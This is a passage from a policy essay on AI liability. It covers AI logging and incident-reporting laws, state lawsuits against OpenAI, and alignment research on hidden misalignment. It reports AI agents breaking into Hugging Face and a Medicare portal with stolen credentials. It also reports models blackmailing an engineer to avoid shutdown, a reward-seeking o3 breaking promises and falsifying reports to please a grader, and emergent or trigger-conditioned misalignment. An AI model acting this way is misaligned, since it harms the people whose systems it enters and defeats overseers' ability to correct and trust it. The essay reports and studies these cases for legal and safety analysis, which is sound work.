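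Digital Policy Alert lists a separate duty to report serious incidents as in force since 2 August 2026. But that duty also concerns high-risk systems, and the rules defining them don't apply until December 2027, so the duty may have little effect before then.

Two technical standards are in preparation, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that connects logging to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither was final. The draft of the European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on which events to log and how long to keep the logs. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the international standard, which would leave companies less than six months before the first deadline.

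The logging rules would usually not cover a flattering chatbot or a coding assistant, because neither is high-risk in itself. The Commission's AI Office can order the makers of chatbots such as ChatGPT to keep any data needed to check compliance with the Act. However, the amended Act lets the Office use the information it collects only for the Act's purposes, so a victim could not expect to receive it for a lawsuit.

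### Six months compared with the harms

| Harm | Time before anyone could connect it to the AI system | Would a six-month log still exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Stove fire | Hours | Yes |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 10 days | Yes |
| Break-in at the Medicare portal | 12 weeks | Yes |
| Sewell Setzer's death | 10 months from first use | Only for the last six months |
| Theft through weak encryption | 9 years | No |

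The EU's logging rules would not necessarily cover any of these systems, but the table shows how the minimum compares with the delays. If a type of harm comes to light at a constant rate, two years after the event on average, the chance that someone discovers it within six months is

*1 − e^(−0.5/2)*,

or about 22 percent. Keeping logs for five years would raise the figure to 92 percent.

European product liability law usually allows claims for up to ten years after the sale, so a company that kept logs only for the minimum required time could have deleted them long before a timely claim reached a court. Article 18 of the AI Act, however, requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. A victim whose harm emerged slowly might therefore find records of how the company designed and tested the system, but no log of what it did to her.

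Privacy is a more serious reason for the short period than storage costs, which are probably too low to explain it, at least for text. If 700 million people each produced 100 kilobytes of conversation a week, a year's worth would take up about 3.6 petabytes, or 7% of the 50 petabytes that OpenAI searched in 2026.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California, New York and Illinois are among the American states that require developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from when the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred.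 Its amendments take effect on 1 January 2027 and bring the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a high threshold for reporting. Loss of control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm is reportable if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

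When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) also concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

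Both states require a developer to report a model that deceives it in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk. This duty comes closer to covering hidden misalignment than anything in tort law does, but it applies only after the developer has caught the model acting on that disposition.

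These reports would do little to help a victim sue. SB 53, as passed by the California Legislature, requires them to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests, and the agencies' published annual summaries will be anonymous. Neither law requires the developer to tell the people it harmed. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeated violations in New York. A state could still act on an incident it learned about, so the reports may be more useful to public enforcers than to victims.

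### Black boxes in cars

Cars offer a precedent for using machine records in lawsuits. Nearly all new American cars have an event data recorder, a small memory that saves a few seconds of data when the car detects a crash. A 2006 federal rule standardizes what the recorders store, including speed, braking and seat belt use, though it doesn't require carmakers to install them. Carmakers that do must make sure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available. An injured driver's expert can therefore read the data without the manufacturer's cooperation, but no such tool exists for an AI company's logs.

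The recordings have helped both sides. In *Bachman v. General Motors* (2002), an Illinois driver said her airbag had gone off for no reason and made her crash. The recorder indicated that the crash had set off the airbag, and she lost. In *Matos v. State* (2005), a Florida appeals court upheld the use of a recording that put a driver's speed at 114 miles per hour before a collision that killed two people. Federal investigators examined recorders from 58 Toyotas whose drivers had reported sudden acceleration. More than half showed no braking, which suggested that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

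A case against Tesla shows why it matters who holds the data. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, killed a young woman in Florida and badly injured her boyfriend. Tesla said it did not have important crash data. The plaintiffs' expert recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. In August 2025 a jury ordered the company to pay $243 million.

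Recorders can also prevent accidents if someone reads them. Wouters and Bos found in 2000 that vehicle fleets had about 20 percent fewer accidents after installing data recorders. The drivers knew the recorders were there, so the result depends on people changing their behavior. An AI model wouldn't necessarily respond to monitoring the same way, but the company that trains it might.

A car can keep only the few seconds of data around a crash and overwrite the rest because a crash is easy to detect. Few AI harms are that obvious when they happen. A chatbot company can't tell in advance which conversations will delay someone's cancer treatment, so it would have to keep nearly all of them.

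### The fight over deleted ChatGPT conversations

In a copyright case in May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times had sued the company in 2023 for training models on its articles, and wanted to know whether ChatGPT had been reproducing them for users. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it, and news publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their conversations.

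OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break promises to hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. Users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and finances, and had no say in whether those conversations were kept. The general duty to preserve new conversations ended in September 2025, but the dispute over existing ones continued. Wang ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million conversations after removing identifying details, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026. OpenAI said more than 99.99 percent of them were irrelevant, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones.

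A sample like this could be good evidence of a disposition. An expert could measure how often the model flattered users across 20 million conversations, or compare one version with the next. But because the names have been removed, the sample could establish that a model often gave harmful reassurance without identifying who received it.

As a compromise, the company could give users digitally signed copies of their conversations and then delete its own. A user could later prove what the chatbot had told her, and the company would hold less private information. This would not help a job applicant or a clinic patient who had never used the system, and researchers could no longer look for patterns across users.

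### Agents with names

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) lists "delayed and diffuse impacts" among the risks that justify making agents easier to trace. It considers three measures: identifiers that show when an agent is involved, real-time monitoring that can stop a harmful action, and activity logs for later investigation. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving an identifier to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could then look up information such as who developed it and whether it had been involved in earlier incidents.

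Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds a way to bind an agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. In the pharmacy example, the database would accept changes only from agents with valid identifiers, and the lawyer could find both the vendor and the developer from one entry.

Identifiers work best for agents that have a reason to present them. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face with other people's credentials, and an agent that steals credentials is unlikely to identify itself. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but an agent might pretend to be a person, and strict checks would also inconvenience people. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the companies that collect the data. They suggest that when individuals run their own agents, cloud computing companies and the services those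 agents use could keep some of the records.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a private computer with no logging, and its developer will never see what it does. If that copy sends a fraudulent email, the email service will have a record, but probably not one that identifies the model. If it persuades its user to stop taking a medicine, there may be no outside record.

### Acts without dispositions

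Even a perfect log records only what a model did, not what it would have done in other circumstances. The pharmacy's log could show that the agent guessed at one unclear dose, but not whether it tends to guess whenever information is missing. An expert could investigate that by comparing thousands of entries or running the model on new prescriptions. If the disposition has not yet affected any prescription, the log will contain no evidence of it.

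Some logs also include the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. A court should therefore be cautious about treating a harmless explanation in a log as proof that the model had no harmful tendency.

### Why keep evidence against yourself?

Keeping good logs may make it easier for injured people to win lawsuits against a company. Suppose 100 injured users sue a company each year for $1 million each. With complete logs, 60 of them can prove their case, and the company can use the logs to clear itself in the other 40. Without logs, only 20 can prove their case, so the company saves $40 million a year by not keeping them, despite losing evidence in its favor. If courts instead presumed causation whenever logs were missing, and 90 of the 100 users won as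 a result, keeping logs would save the company $30 million a year.

American federal courts seldom go that far. A judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to a company only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. The duty to preserve records normally starts when the company should anticipate a lawsuit. A company that routinely deletes its logs every 30 days, or never creates them, usually faces little risk under this rule.

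Courts have been tougher on defendants that already had a duty to keep records. In *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987), a Florida hospital could not produce an adequate report of a patient's operation. The state's supreme court held that if the gap prevented her from proving her case, the hospital would have to prove that it had not been negligent. In *Keefe v. Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a shipping company had breached its duty to measure the noise on its ships. Britain's Court of Appeal assessed a crew member's claim for hearing loss generously because the company had caused the lack of evidence.

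*Keefe* is the more promising precedent for AI because the company had never collected the data. But both rulings depended on an existing duty. The AI Act will create a logging duty for high-risk systems, and under the EU's new product liability directive, withholding evidence will count against a company. Developers of most chatbots and coding assistants have no comparable duty, so they can still reduce their legal risk by keeping fewer records.

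A logging duty is easier to enforce than a duty to investigate, because a court can check whether a log exists without knowing what it contains. But the duty doesn't make a company read its logs. OpenAI had records of the Medicare break-in from the day it happened, but took up to 54 days to discover the break-in in those records.

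## Can a company be sued when no individual victim comes forward?

An injured person usually can't demand to see an AI company's logs before suing, but a state attorney general often can. Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states on 12 June 2026. The subpoena, which James could issue without naming an injured New Yorker, demanded records on how ChatGPT keeps users engaged, how it handles health data, and ChatGPT's sycophancy.

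An ordinary tort claim needs an injured plaintiff, but there are other ways to take a company to court.

| Route | Who may sue | What the plaintiff must prove about individuals | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | State attorneys general, and in some states local prosecutors | Nothing, if the state seeks only penalties or an injunction | Court orders, civil penalties, refunds |
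| Suit on behalf of residents | A state | Depends on the claim; sometimes statistics are enough | Court orders, sometimes damages |
| Public nuisance | Mainly state and local governments | That the company helped create a public danger, not that it hurt a particular person | Removal of the danger at the company's expense |
| Injunction for a private group | In California, a group that has itself lost money or staff time | Only the group's own loss | Court orders, but no damages |
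| Medical monitoring | People exposed to a hazard but not yet ill | Exposure and a higher risk, not illness | The cost of medical tests |

### Penalties without a victim

State consumer laws prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. In Florida, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, to their detriment. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

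A California case about pelvic mesh implants shows how large these penalties can become. The state accused Johnson & Johnson of hiding the implants' risks in its marketing. The trial judge imposed a $1,250 penalty for each misleading brochure or other communication. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties for about 242,000 violations. California did not have to prove that the mesh had injured any particular woman.

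State lawsuits for civil penalties could address harms too small for private lawsuits. In the earlier example, a shopping assistant overcharges two million customers by $3 each. If its developer advertised that it finds the lowest price, California could seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each sale as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $5 billion for $6 million of harm. To deter the company fully, the penalty per customer has to equal $3 divided by the chance that the state sues. The $2,500 limit is high enough if that chance is at least 0.12 percent. The Supreme Court's single-digit guideline for punitive damages doesn't apply to civil penalties, although the Constitution separately prohibits excessive fines.

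But a deception claim is about what a company says, so the developer could avoid one by dropping the slogan without changing the assistant. A claim that the practice itself is unfair is harder to avoid. Under the test that Florida relies on, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The equivalent federal law also covers practices that are only likely to cause such an injury.

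### Suing for a population

A state can also sue as *parens patriae*, or guardian of its people. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that the state must have its own interest in the health or economic well-being of a substantial part of its population, and cannot sue merely to pursue a few private claims.

Congress lets states that sue over price-fixing calculate their residents' total losses from statistics or samples, without proving any one person's loss. In the earlier example of 3,000 mental health crises, each claimant lost because the probability that the chatbot caused their crisis was only 33 percent. A similar rule for chatbots would let a state recover for the 1,000 crises that the chatbot caused without knowing whose they were. Congress has passed no such rule for AI, and even with one, a state would need a study large enough to detect the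 effect.

Public nuisance, the theory behind California's lead paint settlement, also lets a government sue on behalf of a whole community. A private person can sue under it only if their harm differs in kind from everyone else's. Courts disagree about whether it covers products. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment, reasoning that nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product. Rhode Island's supreme court had earlier rejected that state's lead paint claim, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint. That objection is weaker against a chatbot company, which still runs the model and can change it.

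### Private groups and people at risk

Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that a doctors' association met this requirement by diverting staff time to oppose an insurer's policy. Federal courts are stricter. The US Supreme Court ruled in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that a group cannot gain the right to sue by spending money to oppose the defendant's actions.

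Private groups have a stronger position in the EU, where approved consumer organizations can seek an injunction against a breach of the AI Act that may harm consumers collectively. They do not have to prove that anyone lost anything or that the company was careless. An organization that knew a chatbot was manipulating vulnerable users could therefore try to stop the manipulation before any of them was hurt.

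Courts developed medical monitoring claims in cases about toxic chemicals. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), people who lived beside a California landfill had drunk well water containing carcinogens, but none of them had cancer. The state's supreme court held that people in this position can recover the cost of regular checkups if medical evidence shows the exposure made the checkups necessary. Courts consider how much the risk has risen, how serious the disease is and whether early detection would help. Many other states refuse these claims without a present injury.

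The doctrine would rarely help chatbot users. If a mental health screening cost $20, screening all 100 million users in the earlier example would cost $2 billion, or $2 million for each of the 1,000 crises the chatbot caused, even if the test caught every one. Monitoring suits weak encryption better, because an engineer can cheaply search for a known flaw and replace the code before a theft. But the doctrine covers the risk of illness, not of a data breach. In both cases, the claimants would have to know what they had been exposed to.

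### The states' suits over ChatGPT

Florida's suit of 1 June 2026 was the first by a state, and it combines several of these routes. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Four of its ten counts rely on the state's consumer protection law, five are tort claims and one is for public nuisance. Florida wants civil penalties, damages and orders barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting young children's data without parental consent.

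Besides suicides and mass shootings, Florida alleges that ChatGPT has weakened users' critical thinking, a harm few individuals would sue over. It also alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed to test its models adequately. That allegation could matter for hidden misalignment, because a state can check whether a company ran the tests it advertised before the model hurts anyone. The tort counts look weaker because Florida seeks damages for injuries to "Florida's general public", and a court may want to know who was injured and how badly.

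OpenAI moved Florida's suit against it to federal court (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September a federal judge sent the suit back to state court for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that large parts of their complaints are identical. The main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. Their examples of harm include bad tax advice as well as suicide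 and violence. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

The eight states want civil penalties, damages and orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted industry-wide policies.

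Oregon followed on 17 November with a suit under its own consumer protection law. *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026) puts the amount at $2.035 billion. Oregon allows a penalty of up to $25,000 per willful violation, so the sum would equal the maximum penalty for exactly 81,400 violations. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) describes the money as damages for Oregonians. Attorney General Dan Rayfield told OPB that the suit arose from incidents across the country rather than a specific incident in Oregon. A private plaintiff could not sue on that basis.

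### Two suits over the Hugging Face attack

On 29 September, a New York nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco, although OpenAI's agents had not attacked it. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack. LASST seeks an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorization, but no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

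LASST accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-crime law. That law lets the owner of a hacked computer sue, but Hugging Face, the owner here, is not a party to the suit. LASST therefore relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge business practices that break other laws. LASST also cites California's section 1714.46, which bars defendants from blaming the AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

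Knowledge may be the harder element to prove, because the computer-crime law covers only someone who *knowingly* gains access or causes it. LASST argues that OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or willful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The June alerts and the decision to switch off safeguards support this argument. A company that had no warning of its model's disposition would have a much better defense.

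California's suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, avoids the question of who owned the computers. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The state seeks an injunction, penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Lecher's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI objected that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company faces, which is a weak defense even if true.

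By early December, no court appeared to have decided whether any of these suits by LASST and the states was legally sound. The only significant ruling sent Florida's case back to state court.

### The Meta settlement

The most encouraging precedent for the states is Meta's August 2026 settlement over children's safety on its platforms, though published figures for it differ widely. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, gives $18 billion, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports that the states' consumer protection strategy won $942 million. The two figures may cover different things.

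Even the lower figure is 157 times the $6 million that a jury awarded K.G.M., and the states obtained it without proving what had caused any one teenager's depression. They did so about three years after the main group of suits in 2023, compared with almost five years for their tobacco litigation.

The states suing OpenAI have less bargaining power than those that sued Meta. Forty-two attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, whereas eleven states have filed the suits described here. More could join, since many states have similar consumer protection laws, a point that Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* makes about an earlier suit by Kentucky. A settlement creates no precedent, so Meta's payment doesn't show that a court would have ruled against it, let alone against a chatbot company.

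### Following the headlines

These suits seriously weaken the claim that liability needs a victim who knows what happened. If a court ordered OpenAI to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, the order would protect people who never noticed the flattery as well as those who sued over it. Penalties could also make a company pay for small losses spread across millions of users.

Still, a state can't act on a problem until someone notices it, and so far states have mostly noticed problems that were already in the news. Florida's complaint relied on shootings and suicides. When the state asked for a temporary injunction in September, it cited the agents' break-ins, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). Oregon's case depended on victims elsewhere, though the state didn't need a victim of its own.

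Sycophancy is the closest the states have come to pursuing a disposition for its own sake. Attorneys general raised "serious concerns" about sycophantic outputs in a letter to 13 AI companies, and 42 states subpoenaed information about them. But the problem was already public, since OpenAI had openly withdrawn an update that made its model flatter users in April 2025, and families had blamed sycophancy for deaths.

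A state investigation can uncover incidents that outsiders did not know about. California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. But Attorney General Bonta opened that investigation because of the Hugging Face attack, and Stanciuc reports that Bonta's subpoena produced mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. An attorney general has better access to a company's records than a private victim does, but may still have difficulty getting them.

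### Orders about models that have hurt nobody

None of these suits rests only on a disposition that has not yet caused harm, but some of the remedies would apply to models that do not exist yet. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the temporary injunction Florida requested would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Xinhua reports that some of the eight states' demands would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Florida's design-defect claim also lists human extinction among ChatGPT's dangers.

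The states had made a similar demand outside court. On 3 August, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman that OpenAI's failure to ensure its products' safety posed "an imminent risk". According to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they told the company to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them responsibly.

If a court granted such an order, the company would have to look for hidden misalignment whether or not anyone had been hurt. That would be the best counterexample so far to the argument that liability does not depend on dispositions. But the judge would have to define what counts as demonstrating alignment, because a vague order might be overturned on appeal. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court cancelled a Federal Trade Commission order against a medical laboratory because the order required "reasonable"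 data security without saying what that meant. The Commission had acted after a file on 9,300 patients leaked, although there was no evidence that anyone had misused it.

Courts can stop a specific danger before it causes the feared harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical landfill above an abandoned mine and remove the waste. Villagers had complained of dust and odors, but the greater fear was that the ground would sink and release the chemicals. That had not happened, but the court acted because experts had explained how it probably would happen.

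A state could bring a similar case against an AI developer if it had comparable evidence. Suppose an evaluation showed that a model for managing hospital records alters entries whenever its inputs suggest there will be no audit, but no hospital had used the model yet. An attorney general who obtained the results could ask a court to block the release, and could add a deception claim if the developer had advertised the model as safe. The state would probably need the developer or a whistleblower to provide that evidence, and a developer worried about such a suit might not run the evaluation.

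## Does pressure on visible failures leave hidden misalignment in place?

Most damages awards and court orders respond to a failure that someone has noticed. If visible and hidden failures share causes, a company that fixes the visible ones also reduces the hidden ones. But if the causes are separate, or the usual fixes work only on behavior that people check, the hidden failures remain and the AI only appears safer. Experiments on trained models offer evidence for both hypotheses.

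### Passing the test without improving elsewhere

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several AI companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to train this behavior away. The company first trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, all showing the model declining to do something unethical. Its average rate of misbehavior on three such tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the model in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much of this data.

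Training on test-like cases almost solved the problem on those tests, but it did not reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehavior in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Anthropic had used it on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

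A company facing lawsuits over one notorious failure would have a strong reason to train its model on similar cases, and better test results would look good in court. But the training might not improve the model's behavior in other situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

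Pressure on visible failures may leave hidden misalignment in place because a model learns what its developer checks. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. One model can score well by doing what its developer intends, and another by working out what the grader rewards. The two act the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

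Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although completing its coding task meant breaking that promise.

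| | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. A developer that saw only the 9 percent figure would miss this and think the model was fairly trustworthy. If lawsuits led a developer to reward honesty only where victims could check, a model like this might learn to be honest only in those cases.

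The method seems fairly reliable. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, it usually identified which of these each model had been trained to please. The late version of o3 was also much more sensitive to the grader in a second test, which gave it an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator. But the effect was weaker in some coding tasks, and these versions of o3 lacked the safety training that a commercial model receives. The experiment shows that training for high scores can produce this disposition, but it doesn't measure how much of it remains in the models people use.

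OpenAI researchers also found in 2025 that penalizing visible signs of misbehavior, such as a model writing that it plans to cheat, can remove the signs without stopping the behavior.

### One fault behind many failures

The best evidence for shared causes comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers containing undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests did not become misaligned in this way.

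A customer's security team could find the insecure code, but a user might never recognize the bad medical advice. Both came from the same training data. If a customer had sued over the code and the developer had retrained the model without that data, the medical advice would have improved too, even though no patient had complained.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including law, personal finance and car maintenance. Bad advice in any of the eight caused broad misalignment, and good advice did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. In every misaligned model they examined, they found a pattern of internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". Suppressing it reduced the misalignment.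 *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure code also made models from four families less aligned, including two recent Chinese ones.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests the idea of a shared cause more directly. It identified a small set of internal directions that four unrelated areas of bad training had in common, and that the model had before any of this training. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning kept the rate of broad misalignment at 0 percent, compared with 27.7 percent without blocking. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of cases.

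These results make it plausible that fixing one visible failure could prevent hidden ones. But the researchers deliberately created the fault, and hidden misalignment in commercial models may have other causes. In a more realistic experiment, Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. The models became more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned.

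Even when failures share a cause, a visible failure may not reveal which hidden ones accompany it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often differed greatly in which kinds they showed. A developer that learned of one failure from a lawsuit would therefore have to test for the others separately.

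### Repairs that leave a trigger behind

A shared cause helps only if the developer removes it. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 harmless training examples were enough to eliminate the misalignment that insecure code had caused, at least on their tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such repairs still work when a question resembles the bad training data.

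In one experiment, researchers trained models on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent helpful conversation. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1 percent. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to answer in a code-like template, the rates rose to 22.3 and 31.2 percent. In another experiment, 20 percent of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was ordinary recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip.

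Training on harmless data after the harmful data worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 examples of good behavior, a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41 percent of questions in the code-like format. That was still about ten times its rate on standard questions, but the repair was more than cosmetic. Dubiński and colleagues say such measures may be worthwhile if developers understand their limits.

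The timing of a repair may also matter. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking the shared directions during training prevented the misalignment, but editing the model's weights afterward left the disposition in place. Lawsuits usually come after a company has trained and released a model, when the quickest responses are a filter, an edit or a little more training. The lawsuits could still influence how the company trains its next model.

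### Repairs that reach other situations

Kutasov and colleagues wrote Anthropic's most successful training data, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. These conversations did not resemble the blackmail test, yet about 3 million tokens (word fragments) of them reduced misbehavior on the three tests as much as 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The resulting model also did better on the separate audit than the models trained on test-like examples.

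Training on stories about AI systems acting well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, had similar success. It reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

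The broader repair used about 28 times less training data than the patch, which is an important counterexample to the assumption that a thorough repair takes more resources. But the data needed careful preparation. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

The two approaches scored about equally well on the original tests, and only the audit showed which was better. A company that measured only the behavior at issue in a lawsuit might still choose the better method because it needed less data. But the company would have to discover that method first, and it could not know the method was better.

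*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides further evidence that fixes can work beyond the cases they were developed on. In the study, AI agents developed training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original safety score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent.

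If fixes this good become easy to make, liability for visible failures could accomplish a great deal. But all ten problems already had public tests, which gave the agents a score to improve. A disposition that nobody has thought to measure has no such score. These methods therefore have much the same limit as tort law, since both work only after someone notices the problem.

### How companies have responded to pressure

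Experiments on models can show which repairs work, but not which ones companies choose when they face lawsuits or penalties. Evidence on those choices comes mostly from other industries.

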